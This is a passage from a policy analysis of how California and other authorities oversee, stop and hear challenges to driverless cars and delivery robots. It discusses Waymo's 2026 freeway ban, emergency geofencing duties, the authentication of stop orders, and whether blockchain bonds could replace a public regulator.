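By contrast, an immediate order takes effect before the company gets a hearing, as Waymo's freeway ban shows. The DMV added the restriction to Waymo's permit on 11 November 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), on the grounds that the cars posed an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). If Waymo received the order that day, it had until 16 November to request a hearing, which the DMV would have to hold by 7 December. The company could have been off California's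 freeways for almost four weeks before anyone ruled on its objection.

Waymo would also have had a weak case, because its recall of 19 November gave the DMV a separate ground for immediate suspension. A company in this position may do better to fix the fault and send the DMV the data, since the department must lift the restriction without a hearing once it is satisfied with the data.

At a hearing on an immediate suspension, the company has to show why the suspension should not continue. The hearing can only consider the grounds listed in the regulation, which could be unfair when the fault lies with somebody else. SVLG urged the DMV not to suspend a developer's permit automatically because of a trucking company's failings, such as poor maintenance. The final text allows, but does not require, an immediate suspension when the trucking company has lost its own permit. If the DMV used that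 power, the hearing might consider only whether the trucking company had lost its permit, and not who was responsible for the poor maintenance.

The DMV's own staff run the hearing, but the department might still make the final decision even if an outside judge presided. In a DMV case against Tesla, an administrative law judge heard the evidence. The judge's decision was only a proposal, according to SCVNews, and the DMV adopted it with a different penalty. A company that loses can still ask a court, which is independent of the DMV, to review the department's decision.

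### What makes a challenge effective

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that New York could not cut off a person's welfare payments without first telling her why and giving her a hearing. The decision-maker had to be impartial and state reasons. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court weighed the recipient's interest, the risk of a mistake and the government's interest, and let the government stop disability payments before a full hearing. Similar reasoning supports the DMV's immediate orders, because a serious danger to people on the freeway matters more than three weeks of lost fares.

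*Contestable AI by Design* (2022), by Kars Alfrink and colleagues, recommends that AI systems explain their behaviour and give people a way to request human review. For a delivery robot, a large identification number and a staffed telephone line would be a reasonable start.

An effective challenge needs five things:

- **Standing** is the right to bring the challenge.
- **Notice** means finding out, in time to object, what happened and who is responsible.
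- **Reasons** are an explanation specific enough to dispute.
- An **independent decider** has no stake in the result and did not make the decision under challenge.
- A **remedy** is something the decider can order, such as payment or a change to a permit.

| Challenger | Standing | Notice | Reasons | Independent decider | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Injured pedestrian | Yes, in court | Only if she can identify the company | Yes, if the court rules on her claim | Yes | Money, often years later |
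| Disabled resident whose path a robot blocks | Can report it; a lawsuit is uncertain | Often none | None owed for a report | Only in court | None assured |
| Police officer | Can issue a notice for a road vehicle | Sees the violation, but may never hear the outcome | None owed | No, the DMV decides | None, unless the DMV acts |
| Operator | Yes | Yes, in writing | Yes | Only in court, after the DMV's hearing | A lifted or reduced order |

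The operator has the most complete set of rights. This is justified because the state is taking something valuable from a particular company, and hearings exist for such cases. It would be wrong to weaken those rights just because other people have fewer.

An injured pedestrian has a real but slow way to contest a robot's action. Police can start the process by issuing a notice, but they have no part in the decision, and officers who never learn what came of their notices may stop issuing them.

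The disabled resident is in the weakest position, although she may meet the robots every day. Disability law gives her some leverage over a city that lets its sidewalks become impassable, but her claim against a company whose robot blocked a ramp for ten minutes and then left is less clear. If the machine was a delivery robot, the police notice is probably unavailable too, because it covers vehicles that need a DMV permit for public roads. She can protest when a robotaxi company applies to carry passengers, but the commission may tell her, as it told San Diego's transport agency, that street obstruction is a matter for the DMV. The DMV will accept her report but does not have to answer it. ETHOS, the blockchain scheme, would let anyone bring a complaint before a jury, but it is still a proposal.

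The federal defect petition is a model for handling complaints about blocked curb ramps without a trial for each one. NHTSA has to answer a petition by a deadline and explain any refusal. California's DMV, or a city that permits delivery robots, could accept a similar duty for credible reports of obstruction. Officials would worry about getting too many complaints, some of them trivial or false, but they could answer them in groups, by company and location. Fifty reports about the same ramp deserve a ruling even if a single report may not, and the company should have to produce its logs before officials decide.

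## Who can stop a robot, how fast, and at what risk?

Complaints and hearings take weeks, but a robotaxi driving towards a fire hose has to stop within seconds. The car's own software can act fastest. Public officials act more slowly, though some can stop far more cars at once.

### From one car to a whole fleet

California's rules include several ways to stop a driverless car.

| Means | Who can use it | What it stops | How fast |
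| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On-board stop | The car's own software | One car | At once, if the software notices the problem |
| Remote staff | The company, or an emergency official who calls it | One car at a time | The company must answer the call within 30 seconds |
| Manual override | Police and firefighters at the scene | One car | As soon as somebody reaches it |
| Geofencing directive | Emergency officials, including dispatchers | One company's cars in a mapped area | The company must redirect its fleet within two minutes |
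| Permit restriction | The DMV | Part of a company's service in the state | At once for an imminent hazard, otherwise usually after 30 days |
| Suspension or revocation | The DMV | All of a company's driverless service in the state | A suspension can take effect at once for an imminent hazard |

Only the car's own software can reliably prevent an imminent crash. A car at 65 mph covers about 95 feet a second, so a remote command that arrives one second late may be useless. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires companies' safety cases to state the average and maximum delays on the link to remote staff. In the 30 seconds a company has to answer an official's call, the same car could travel more than half a mile. Remote staff and officials are mainly useful when a car is stuck, is heading somewhere dangerous or keeps making the same mistake.

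Police can also stop a driverless car by raising a hand, but only if the software recognizes the signal and keeps obeying it. One of Waymo's two November recalls followed a collision in which something blocked a car's view of the officer directing it, though a human driver would have remembered that the officer was still there.

### Thirty seconds to answer, two minutes to redirect

Since 1 July 2026, the California Vehicle Code has required companies with driverless cars to run a free telephone line for emergency officials whenever those cars are on public roads. The operator who answers must know the status of the whole fleet and be able to immobilise a car, move it as the official directs, or let the official move it. An officer beside a car can reach the same kind of operator within 30 seconds through a two-way voice link. If the car has an override system, the company must give police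 and firefighters access to it in an emergency and train them to use it.

These duties would have helped the 911 dispatcher who waited almost an hour for Waymo during the San Francisco power cut. But the law only sets a time limit for the company to answer, and sets none for moving a car that is in the way.

The statute exempts heavy trucks from the voice link and the override access, although a truck stuck across two lanes is much harder to push aside than a car. It lets the DMV write separate requirements for trucks. If federal vehicle standards override the voice link requirement, as Inside Global Tech warns they might, the telephone line requirement should remain in force because it adds no equipment to the vehicle.

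Under the statute, emergency officials can also send the company an "emergency geofencing message". They identify a place by address, intersection or coordinates, and set a duration that they can later extend. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

The cars themselves may take longer to leave. The California DMV press release makes the duty sound stricter by saying that cars inside the zone must exit and no others may enter. An early draft of the regulation came close to that, prohibiting driverless cars from operating in the area until the agency that sent the message let them return, as the January revision shows (California DMV, 2026). Commenters objected that this went further than the statute, and the DMV changed the wording to match the statute.

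The change was reasonable, because no company can guarantee that a car boxed in by fire engines will get out. But a car half a mile from a burning building, driving towards it at 25 mph, will arrive in 72 seconds, before the company has to send it any instructions. The DMV can still restrict or suspend the company's permit if its cars enter the zone.

Fire departments also need to prepare before an emergency. An official who wants to start sending these messages must first notify the company, which then has 30 business days to supply the necessary information, so a department that gives notice during a wildfire may wait six weeks for instructions.

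These duties fall only on companies with a DMV permit for autonomous vehicles, so they don't cover sidewalk delivery robots. A city that wants an emergency line for those robots has to require one in its own permits.

### Waymo's freeway ban

On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past a ramp-closure sign into a freeway construction zone, and on 19 April there were five more such incidents. According to the recall report that Waymo later filed with NHTSA, Waymo's own Field Safety Committee restricted freeway driving until the company had improved the cars' awareness of closures and their response to them.

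On 18 May seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one, told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged. In a video accompanying CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, a Bay Area couple say their Waymo sped through a construction zone with police behind it.

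Waymo stopped freeway driving the next day. On 8 June its Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 cars. The software had sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and had sometimes given more weight to avoiding another hazard than to staying out of the zone. The update corrected those priorities, improved recognition and slowed the car when it might already be in a construction zone. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had driven into one.

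Waymo installed the update between 16 and 29 June and began returning cars to freeways on 25 June. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) dates the resumption to late July, so the June return may have been partial.

In its first recall filing, which NHTSA received on 17 June, Waymo promised "software improvements" and some new protocols but gave almost no detail. A fuller public description came on 2 July, a week after the cars had started returning. NHTSA may have learned more in private, but the filings describe a pause started by Waymo's own committee and don't mention any outside approval for ending it.

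The update didn't solve the problem. The November recall lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, according to Potter, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, on Interstate 280, a Waymo car tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars running a "traffic break", a moving roadblock that slows the traffic behind it. Rivers reports that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder. An officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

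On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California. The order restricted both Waymo's driverless-testing permit and its deployment permit. If it had covered only deployment, Waymo might have kept running the same cars on the same freeways as unpaid tests.

The public learned of the order on 17 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the DMV's spokesman, who attributed the order to "recurring incursions" into zones where people were working and said that earlier restrictions and fixes had not stopped them. Before the cars can return, Waymo must show that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain. The DMV will decide after reviewing the evidence, and it has set no date.

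Waymo also paused freeway trips in the rest of the country. It had offered them in the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). California's DMV has no authority over the last three, but the cars there have the same problem. Waymo would have found it hard to defend a freeway crash in Phoenix after a regulator had called its freeway driving an imminent hazard.

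A state regulator's order therefore led to a national pause, but officials in Arizona, Florida and Texas had no say in it. They also had reason to want the news sooner, because if Waymo stopped freeway driving in their states only when the order became public, road crews there worked for up to six days near cars that California already considered too dangerous for its own freeways.

Waymo still had no permanent repair by 30 November, so its driverless cars stayed off the freeways. It continues to test there with trained specialists behind the wheel.

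### Was six days fast enough?

By Potter's dates, the DMV took six days from the Burlingame incident to issue the order, and Waymo's cars entered closed lanes three more times in that time, all on 9 November. KQED's account implies a shorter delay, because it places both incidents that led to the order in the week before 17 November. If the three Burlingame cars were the ones the recall lists for 9 November, the DMV acted within two days.

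Either would be much faster than in 2023, when the DMV suspended Cruise's permits 22 days after the crash. At that time, the DMV had to establish that Cruise had given it an incomplete account. In November 2026, it had a viral video of the traffic break, the Highway Patrol's own experience and a known fault from the spring.

The ordinary 30 days' notice would have been far too slow. At the rate of the previous five weeks, Waymo's cars would have entered closed lanes another six or seven times during that period, though perhaps some of those entries would have been outside California.

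In May, Waymo stopped its cars within a day. An operator can act faster than a regulator if it wants to, because it controls the software and doesn't need legal grounds. But between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo's cars kept driving on freeways while eight incidents occurred. The public record doesn't show how many of those the DMV knew about.

### Was the ban proportionate?

Waymo's best defence is its safety record. The company analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, Fortune reported in November. Waymo also claims 95% fewer serious crashes. If those figures are roughly right, taking its cars off the road could lead to more injuries.

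But an average over all roads can hide a problem on one kind of road. Suppose human drivers would have 100 injury crashes over a certain distance, two of them on freeways. Waymo's cars, driving the same miles on the same roads, have 18, six of them on freeways. Waymo could truthfully report 82% fewer injury crashes even though its cars were three times as dangerous as human drivers on freeways. (These numbers are invented, and nothing suggests that Waymo's freeway record is that bad.)

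Freeways probably make up a small share of the 270 million miles. Waymo began offering freeway trips in Los Angeles in November 2025 and stopped them the following May. Construction zones are a tiny part of any freeway, but people work there on foot, a few feet from fast traffic. The analysis also ended in June, before any of the autumn incidents.

None of those incidents caused a collision, so they wouldn't have changed Waymo's crash figures in any case. Eleven incursions are too few to support the argument Waymo could make that the danger was small. If each incursion had a one-in-ten chance of ending in a collision, there would still be about a 31% chance that none of the eleven did. The DMV's test for an imminent hazard also doesn't require anyone to have been hurt.

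Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". They are extremely rare relative to its half a million trips a week, but most of those trips never go near a closed freeway lane. A fairer measure would be how often the cars handle a closed lane correctly when they come to one.

The ban was proportionate, mainly because Waymo had already tried narrower measures. After the Phoenix incidents, it restricted freeway driving and gave the cars better information about planned closures. After the Bay Area incidents, it paused freeway driving, updated every car and added remote help, but cars were entering closed lanes again by October. Telling Waymo to keep out of construction zones wouldn't have been enough, because the cars were already supposed to do that.

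A night-time ban might have been enough if most of the incursions happened at night, but the DMV would have needed good evidence of that before letting the cars stay on freeways during the day. Revoking the permit would have been excessive, because the fault seems confined to freeways. A California Assembly briefing describes Waymo as the only autonomous-vehicle company with a deployment permit, so revocation could have ended paid driverless rides in the state. The order let the service continue on city streets.

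Banning Waymo's cars from freeways still has drawbacks. Some passengers will take longer trips on surface streets, which have more junctions and pedestrians, and others will drive themselves or take a taxi on the freeway. If Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers on open freeway, a ban that lasts for years could cause more injuries than it prevents.

How long the halt lasts should therefore depend on evidence, and the DMV could ask for a specific amount. If Waymo's cars handled 3,000 lane closures in a row without a mistake, the DMV could be about 95% confident that they fail at fewer than one in 1,000. Waymo can gather some of that evidence now, with specialists behind the wheel. The closures would have to be varied, and the cars would have to run the software version that Waymo means to put back into service.

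### When stopping is the hazard

Waymo's fleet came to a standstill during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, although nobody had ordered it to stop. Hundreds of cars were sending requests to remote staff at the same time before crossing junctions where the traffic lights were out, which is a sensible precaution for a single car.

A fleet can get into this state quickly. Suppose 40 remote workers each need one minute to answer a request. They can handle 40 requests a minute, and if 60 arrive, 20 cars wait. After ten minutes of this, 200 cars are standing in the road. Some of them block other robotaxis, which then need help too. Doubling the staff would have solved the problem in this example, but the company would be paying twice as many people to sit idle on ordinary nights. It would be cheaper to design cars that need less help at a dark signal, as long as they really can cross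 it safely. (Waymo hasn't confirmed figures like these; they only show how a queue grows.)

A stop order that night would have made things worse by stranding even more cars in the junctions. A geofencing directive might have been little better, because cars leaving the area would have had to cross more dark junctions and request help at each one. The most useful order would probably have been to take no new passengers, finish the current trip if the route was clear, and otherwise park away from traffic.

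Officials therefore need to be able to give more than one kind of order. California lets them have an individual car moved as they direct, which works when a single fire engine is blocked, but clearing hundreds of cars that way would take a long time.

Suspending a whole service can also do harm that is harder to see. A blind passenger who relies on robotaxis may have no easy way home if an authority suspends the service at midnight. The authority should let cars finish the trips they have started, unless the danger is so great that passengers would be safer at the side of the road.

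### What a minimal risk condition can guarantee

The DMV's regulation defines a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash, but it doesn't specify where the car has to stop.

A car that stays stopped will not drive into anybody, and sometimes that is the only guarantee that matters. But another driver can still hit the car, especially at night in a freeway lane. The car may also block an ambulance. Its passengers may have to get out among moving traffic, which can be more dangerous than a slow drive to the next exit.

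Moving to a better place to stop can be dangerous. The Cruise car dragged a woman while trying to pull over. A car should stay put after hitting someone, but if a tyre fails in the middle lane of a freeway, it should usually try to reach the shoulder. To choose correctly, the car must first detect what has happened.

Stopping safely also depends on the car recognising that something is wrong. Waymo's cars drove through construction zones at speed partly because their software sometimes didn't recognise the zones. The June update has the cars slow down when they may be in a construction zone. This makes a collision less severe and gives both the software and the remote staff more time.

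### Checking who sent the order

A criminal could also use any channel that lets an official stop a robot. A forged order could strand passengers, block a street that the police need, or clear a rival company's cars from a busy district. The company therefore has to confirm that each order came from somebody entitled to give it.

Besides the sender's identity, the company needs to know that the sender has the authority to give the order, that nobody altered the message on the way, and that the message is new. A dispatcher in San Diego may be genuine but lack the authority to close streets in San Francisco. Without a check that the message is new, somebody could record a real order on Monday and send it again on Friday. The single-use challenges that ERC-7777 proposes for checking a robot's identity prevent this kind of reuse.

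California's statute allows officials to send geofencing messages by "commonly available communication methods", which presumably include telephone and email. This helps small fire departments that can't afford special equipment, but it also makes it easier for an impostor to send a false message. The statute doesn't specify how a company should verify a message, but both sides have 30 business days to set up the arrangement, which gives them time to agree on a method. The company could issue credentials to each dispatch centre, or call back on a number it already has on file. The DMV can check the method through the company's safety case, which must cover cybersecurity, including that of communications and remote assistance.

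Checking too strictly who is giving an order is also dangerous. During a wildfire, crews arrive from other counties, and a firefighter with a robotaxi parked on her hose can't spend ten minutes recovering a password. The proof required should depend on how much damage a false order could do. Someone standing beside a car could stop it by blocking its path, so the company risks little by accepting that person's request over the voice link to keep it still. Moving the car on a stranger's instructions is riskier, particularly with a passenger inside. An order affecting hundreds of cars should require a credential or a call back.

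Companies also have to decide what a car should do when it loses its connection. If it stops at once, anyone who can jam the signal can stop the fleet, and so can a power cut that takes down the mobile network. If it keeps driving, officials can't reach it. The best compromise is probably for the car to drive just long enough to get out of traffic, then park and wait.

Authentication also protects the public from officials who might misuse geofencing messages. Robotaxis carry cameras, so a police commander might want to clear them from a street where officers are breaking up a protest. The statute allows these messages only in emergencies that demand immediate action. A signed and dated record of each message would let a court or an inspector check whether there had been such an emergency.

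## Can code and staked money replace a public authority?

A California firefighter can order a driverless car out of her way because state law obliges the company to obey. The main difference between on-chain governance and oversight by a regulator is that a smart contract has no such law behind it. It controls only what people have put under its control, usually a bond, an entry in a register and access to paid work. A contract can take $5,000 from an operator's bond without involving an official, but it can't make an unwilling operator hand over a log, send somebody to examine the robot, or bind a company that never joined.

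*Now the Code Runs Itself* (Reijers, Wuisman and colleagues, 2018) defines on-chain governance as the rules and decision procedures written into a blockchain system's code. Off-chain governance is everything else that affects the system, from its developers' habits to national law. A city's robot permit and the court that hears an injury claim are both off-chain in this sense.

### One collision under two systems

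Suppose a delivery robot comes out of an alley at dusk, tips over a woman's wheelchair and drives on. She breaks her wrist, and nobody films the collision. Imagine this happening in two cities. The first requires operators to carry insurance, as Los Angeles does, and to report injuries, as Chicago does. The second has no rules for robots, but the operator has joined a network with the best features of the blockchain proposals: registered identities, bonds, tamper-resistant logs, robots that report on one another, and a jury.

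| | City permit and a court | On-chain network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who learns of it | The city or police, if she complains or the operator reports it | The network, if the robot registers a collision, another robot reports one or she files a claim |
| What counts as proof | Her testimony, medical records, and logs that a court orders the operator to produce | Whatever the network's rules accept, such as signed logs and other robots' reports |
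| Who decides | City officials for the permit, a court for her claim | Jurors, validators or a few people with special keys |
| What happens to the robot | The city can suspend the permit, and police can take the robot away | Its record gets worse and it may lose work, but it stops only if its own software obeys the contract |
| What she receives | Damages from the operator or its insurer, perhaps years later | Part of the bond, if the contract provides for it, perhaps within minutes of a decision |

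The network would pay faster, and its register might help her find out whose robot hit her. But the collision may never be reported to the network. In Symbiotic's example of the undelivered laptop, a customer is waiting for the parcel and will complain. Here no customer is waiting, so if the robot's software classified the bump as a kerb and no other robot was nearby, the network would have no record of the collision until she filed a claim, and she may not know that the network exists.

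Money taken from the operator may also never reach the pedestrian. A contract can "burn" a slashed bond, which destroys the money, or pay it as a bounty to whoever reported the offence. *PACT* (2026), an individual's IETF draft for bond-backed contracts and not an adopted standard, now puts restitution ahead of any bounty or burn. Under the previous version, a defrauded buyer recovered nothing from the bond. Drafters are even more likely to overlook a pedestrian, because she isn't a party to the contract.

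Even if she is first in line, the contract can't pay her more than the bond. If her treatment and lost wages come to $40,000 and the bond is $5,000 (both figures are invented), she needs a court or an insurer for the other $35,000. De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers (2025), in *How to Govern the Confidence Machine?*, doubt that courts can offer an effective remedy where a system is designed so that nobody can be coerced. They add that when identifiable people run a blockchain service, the law can treat them like any other intermediary. A delivery company usually has a name and an office, so she could sue it.

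### The oracle problem

A ledger can show that nobody altered a record later, but not that the record was accurate when it was made. If Cruise had published its car's mistaken "side collision" entry on a blockchain within a second, the ledger would have preserved the error.

Smart contracts also need a definite trigger. Symbiotic explains that automatic slashing works only when somebody has crossed a defined threshold. That suits crypto lending, where a contract can sell a borrower's collateral once its value falls below a set percentage of the loan. Robot collisions also produce measurements, but these are rarely enough to determine who was at fault.

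Suppose a network slashes an operator's bond whenever its robot touches a person while moving faster than 1 mph. In the West Hollywood collision, Serve's robot had already stopped, so this rule would have cleared the company even though Serve blamed its own software. The rule would also punish an operator whose robot rolled into somebody after a drunk person pushed it down a slope. The network could add exceptions, but each would need another sensor reading or a person to judge whether it applied.

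Courts handle unforeseen cases by applying broad standards, such as reasonable care. De Filippi and colleagues give the example of company directors, whose duties a judge can apply after the fact to conduct the company's bylaws never mentioned. A smart contract has no such default rules to fill its gaps.

Symbiotic hopes that secure hardware, nearby witnesses and zero-knowledge proofs will solve the evidence problem. Each would help, but would leave something important unproved.

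A sealed processor protects the robot's data from hackers, but it can't prove that the camera had a clear view. Hu and Rong (2026) point out in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* that such hardware can also prevent even a machine's administrator from seeing what runs inside it. An investigator who needs to rerun the robot's software would have to get past the same seal that protects the evidence.

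Suppose each robot that witnesses a scene like this from nearby misjudges it one time in ten. If three robots err independently, a majority will be wrong about 2.8% of the time. If they all run the same software and misread dim light in the same way, the majority will be wrong 10% of the time, so three reports are no more reliable than one.

A mathematical proof can show that software obeyed a rule, given what it detected. *ERC: Formal Governance Proof Registry for Autonomous Agents*, a 2026 proposal, would have an AI agent prove in each cycle of its operation that its decisions stayed within formally checked limits. Anyone could verify the proof without trusting the operator. For a delivery robot, the limit might be to stop whenever it detects a person within one metre. A robot that failed to detect a person in a wheelchair could hit them and still produce a valid proof. The proof would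 still be good evidence that the operator hadn't switched the limit off.

An operator might also submit no evidence. The earlier version of the IETF draft had no way of recording a delivery, so missing evidence didn't prove fraud and a buyer had no remedy for non-delivery. A robot network could treat a missing log as a breach, but it would then punish operators whose robots had merely lost their connection, whereas a court can ask why the log is missing.

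These methods would still improve the evidence, but somebody has to trust the chip's maker, the people who chose the sensors, and whoever interprets the results. De Filippi and colleagues call blockchain a "confidence machine" because it lets people rely on a process instead of a person, but they argue that this confidence still depends on trusting the people who run the network.

### How large a bond has to be

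Even with perfect evidence, a bond deters carelessness only if it is large enough. Let *c* be the money an operator saves by skipping a precaution, *S* the stake it would lose, and *p* the chance that somebody proves the breach. An operator that cares only about profit will take the precaution if

*p* × *S* > *c*

Suppose, using invented figures, that an operator saves $2,000 by skipping a year of sensor checks on one robot, has staked $5,000, and faces a 0.3 chance that the skipped checks will be proved. Its expected loss is $1,500, so it gains $500 on average by skipping them. The stake would have to exceed about $6,667 to deter the operator.

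If the robot works on quiet streets where the chance of proof is only 0.05, the stake must exceed $40,000. A fleet of 500 such robots would need more than $20 million in bonds. Better evidence is a cheaper solution, because doubling the chance of proof halves the stake required.

Mistaken penalties weaken the deterrent. If the contract also slashes careful operators with probability *q*, the condition becomes (*p* − *q*) × *S* > *c*. With *p* at 0.3 and *q* at 0.1, the stake must exceed $10,000. At that level, a careful operator loses $1,000 on average.

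The same inequality applies to fines, with the fine in place of the stake, so a $115 parking ticket won't deter a robotaxi company if stopping illegally is worth more than that. A bond is easier to collect than a fine because the operator has already deposited the money, but a legislature can set a fine higher than what operators would stake voluntarily.

A permit authority can also stop an operator's robots from running. If losing its permit would cost the operator $1 million in future profit, a 1% chance of losing it adds $10,000 to the expected cost of skipping the checks. Suspension also takes the robots off the street, which protects people from an operator that has miscalculated or doesn't respond to incentives. A network can expel an operator, but the robots keep running if the operator can find work elsewhere.

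### People who never joined

Unlike the operator, the woman in the wheelchair did not agree to the network's rules. In ERC-7777, Liphardt and colleagues worry about jurisdiction, but their example is a robot that somebody has harmed, and they ask which human court would hear its case.

In *Accountability protocols?*, Nabben and De Filippi (2024) found a related problem in finance with Lido, a service that pools people's cryptocurrency and stakes it on Ethereum for them. In 2023 Lido held around 30% of all staked ether, and just 37 operators ran its validators. Ethereum developers feared that these operators could collude or that a flaw in Lido could endanger the whole network. Nabben and De Filippi conclude that making a system answer to one group can make it less accountable to another, and that ordinary users receive whatever accountability the system provides without having much influence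 over it.

Robot bonds would create the same conflict. People who had staked money on an operator would want very strong proof before anyone slashed the bond, while injured pedestrians would want claims to succeed more easily.

Operators can also leave a network to avoid its rules. Hu and Rong warn of "enforcement migration", in which AI agents move to a more permissive blockchain. A delivery company that disliked a network's new rule could register its robots on another network overnight and keep using the same streets. It would still have to follow the city's rules, which apply to any robot on the city's sidewalks.

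Hu and Rong focus mainly on a harder case, AI software that runs on computers all over the world with nobody clearly in charge. They describe an accountability gap, where there is no identifiable person to hold responsible, and an incapacitation gap, where the authorities can find the person responsible but punishing that person doesn't stop the system.

Tornado Cash, a service on Ethereum that hides where money came from, shows the second gap. The United States imposed sanctions on it in August 2022, and a court sentenced its co-founder Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison in 2024. Its smart contracts kept running. Users deposited more than $1.9 billion in the first half of 2024, according to *Blockchain Technology and the Rule of Code* (De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers, 2024).

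A delivery robot is much easier to stop than software alone, because a police officer can seize it. Its software might run anywhere, but the machine that can hit people is on a particular street. This weakens the argument that robots need on-chain governance because the law can't reach them.

The bond is harder to reach. De Filippi and colleagues point out that bailiffs can break down a door to seize physical property, but nobody can seize money held by a smart contract unless the contract's code allows it. If the woman won in court, the operator might have to pay her from other funds while its bond stayed in the contract.

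She could also have trouble finding somebody to sue if a faulty contract trapped her compensation. Craig Wright, who says he invented Bitcoin, claimed that cryptocurrency worth £3 billion had been stolen from his company, Tulip Trading. He argued that Bitcoin's core developers had a duty to write software that would help him recover it. England's High Court rejected the idea that a changing, unidentified group of developers owed such a duty, but the Court of Appeal thought the developers might owe one.

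### Who can change the rules

In 2016 an investment fund called The DAO, which ran on Ethereum smart contracts, raised about $150 million in 28 days. An attacker then used a flaw in its code to take 3.6 million ether, worth roughly $55 million at the time. A letter attributed to the attacker argued that taking the ether was legitimate because the code permitted it.

The code had no rule for getting the money back. Reijers and colleagues describe how, after heated arguments, Ethereum's developers released software that changed the blockchain so investors could recover their money. Miners ran the computers that maintained the ledger, and 89% of them supported the change. The others kept the original version running as a separate blockchain, Ethereum Classic.

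Reijers and colleagues compare this to a state of emergency, in which someone must make a decision that the existing rules don't cover. Ethereum had no agreed procedure for choosing that person, and people who had invested heavily in The DAO had significant influence over the response.

Robot networks will have emergencies too. A satellite-navigation fault could make hundreds of robots appear to have entered forbidden areas, and a contract might slash all their operators' bonds before anyone noticed. Somebody would need to reverse the penalties. Injured people with claims on the same bonds would want a say in how this was done, but the network's code might not give them one.

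Small groups often have considerable power in ordinary times too. De Filippi and colleagues note that many supposedly decentralised organisations are controlled by a few large token holders or by the few people who hold the keys needed to upgrade the contracts. These small groups can change the rules only through procedures already in the code, which does limit their power, but those procedures may give nobody else a vote.

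Forta's *Slashing Policy* shows this in practice. Forta runs a network of bots that detect threats to blockchain systems. Its token holders approved a slashing system that lets the signers of one or more "multisigs", accounts that need several people's signatures to act, determine outcomes. This is sensible because people can consider circumstances that a threshold would miss, but it leaves the decisions to a small tribunal that an injured outsider has no part in choosing.

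### Legitimacy, contestability, transparency and non-domination

Hu and Rong argue that when code governs people, it should meet four conditions. One is *legitimacy*, which requires that someone with the right to make the rules has authorised them. A building's fire exits are legitimate constraints because an elected government authorised the building code. Holders of Fabric's token, ROBO, can vote to authorise rules for their own network, but it is hard to see how their vote could authorise a robot to share a sidewalk with people who own no tokens.

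*Contestability* means that people can challenge, revise and override the rules through a fair process. Hu and Rong suggest expiry dates as one way to allow this, and Chicago's robot pilot already has an expiry date. A proposed Ethereum standard for governing AI agents, *ERC-8220: Onchain AI Governance*, would instead let people declare rights for machines that become irrevocable once "sealed". If a robot's sealed right conflicted with a pedestrian's safety, nobody could correct the mistake within that system.

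On-chain governance does better on *transparency*, which Hu and Rong say requires both open code and an explanation people can understand. Anyone can read the rules OpenMind publishes for its robots, while California's public can't read a robotaxi company's full safety case. But the evidence behind a slashing decision may be much less open if it comes from a sealed processor.

*Non-domination* means that no group can use its control of the system to exercise arbitrary power over others. Here, that group could be large token holders, protocol developers or key holders. Public officials can abuse their power too, but a company can take California's DMV to court, and voters can replace a city council.

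Public authorities don't meet all four conditions either. California's DMV, for example, doesn't have to respond to a disabled resident who reports a blocked ramp. But a legislature could require the DMV to respond without needing token holders' approval.

### What supporters can reply

Courts and regulators also have an oracle problem. NHTSA received a false crash report from Cruise, and a signed log would have been better evidence. But courts can correct mistakes by ordering more evidence, hearing the other side and reversing rulings on appeal, while payments on a blockchain are normally final. A contract could hold the money for 30 days so that a panel could hear objections, which would make the process considerably fairer but also slower.

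Another argument for code is that nobody is exempt from it. De Filippi and colleagues contrast the "rule of code" on a public blockchain with "rule by code", in which a company writes its platform's rules and can change them to suit itself. A contract would slash the largest operator's stake as readily as the smallest's, which should appeal to a start-up whose main competitor has close ties to city hall. But De Filippi and colleagues acknowledge that a rule can be applied equally and still be a bad rule.

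Supporters can also argue that code prevents misconduct instead of punishing it. Hu and Rong compare this to the barrier down the middle of a highway, which works whatever the driver intends. They describe a draft standard, ERC-8183, that releases an AI agent's payment only after an evaluator approves its work. Lifts, charging points and delivery apps could similarly refuse robots that have no registered operator or bond. An unregistered fleet would then struggle to earn money, even if nobody fined it.

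This is the most promising use of on-chain rules for robots, but it works only when a robot needs something from the network. While a robot is crossing a sidewalk, only its own software and brakes keep it away from a wheelchair.

Many cities have no competent authority for sidewalk robots. On-chain governance would probably be better than nothing there, if operators joined. Customers or insurers might insist on it, but without that pressure a careless operator has little reason to join a network that can take its money.

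### Combining a ledger with a public authority

Hu and Rong themselves expect that a defensible system will place technical constraints within institutions that make those constraints legitimate and let people challenge them. A city could do this for delivery robots by requiring some on-chain features as a condition of its permit.

The least risky option is to use the ledger only as evidence. The operator would regularly publish fingerprints of its robots' logs, and a fingerprint of every file it gave to an authority. If Cruise had done this in October 2023, California's DMV could have noticed that San Francisco's officials had received a different video, and asked for it. No money would move automatically, so a false entry couldn't trigger a penalty by itself. The city would still need the power to demand the complete log, because a fingerprint doesn't reveal the log's contents.

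A regulator could do most of this with an ordinary database for less money. A blockchain is worth using mainly when several cities or countries need a shared record and none trusts another to keep it.

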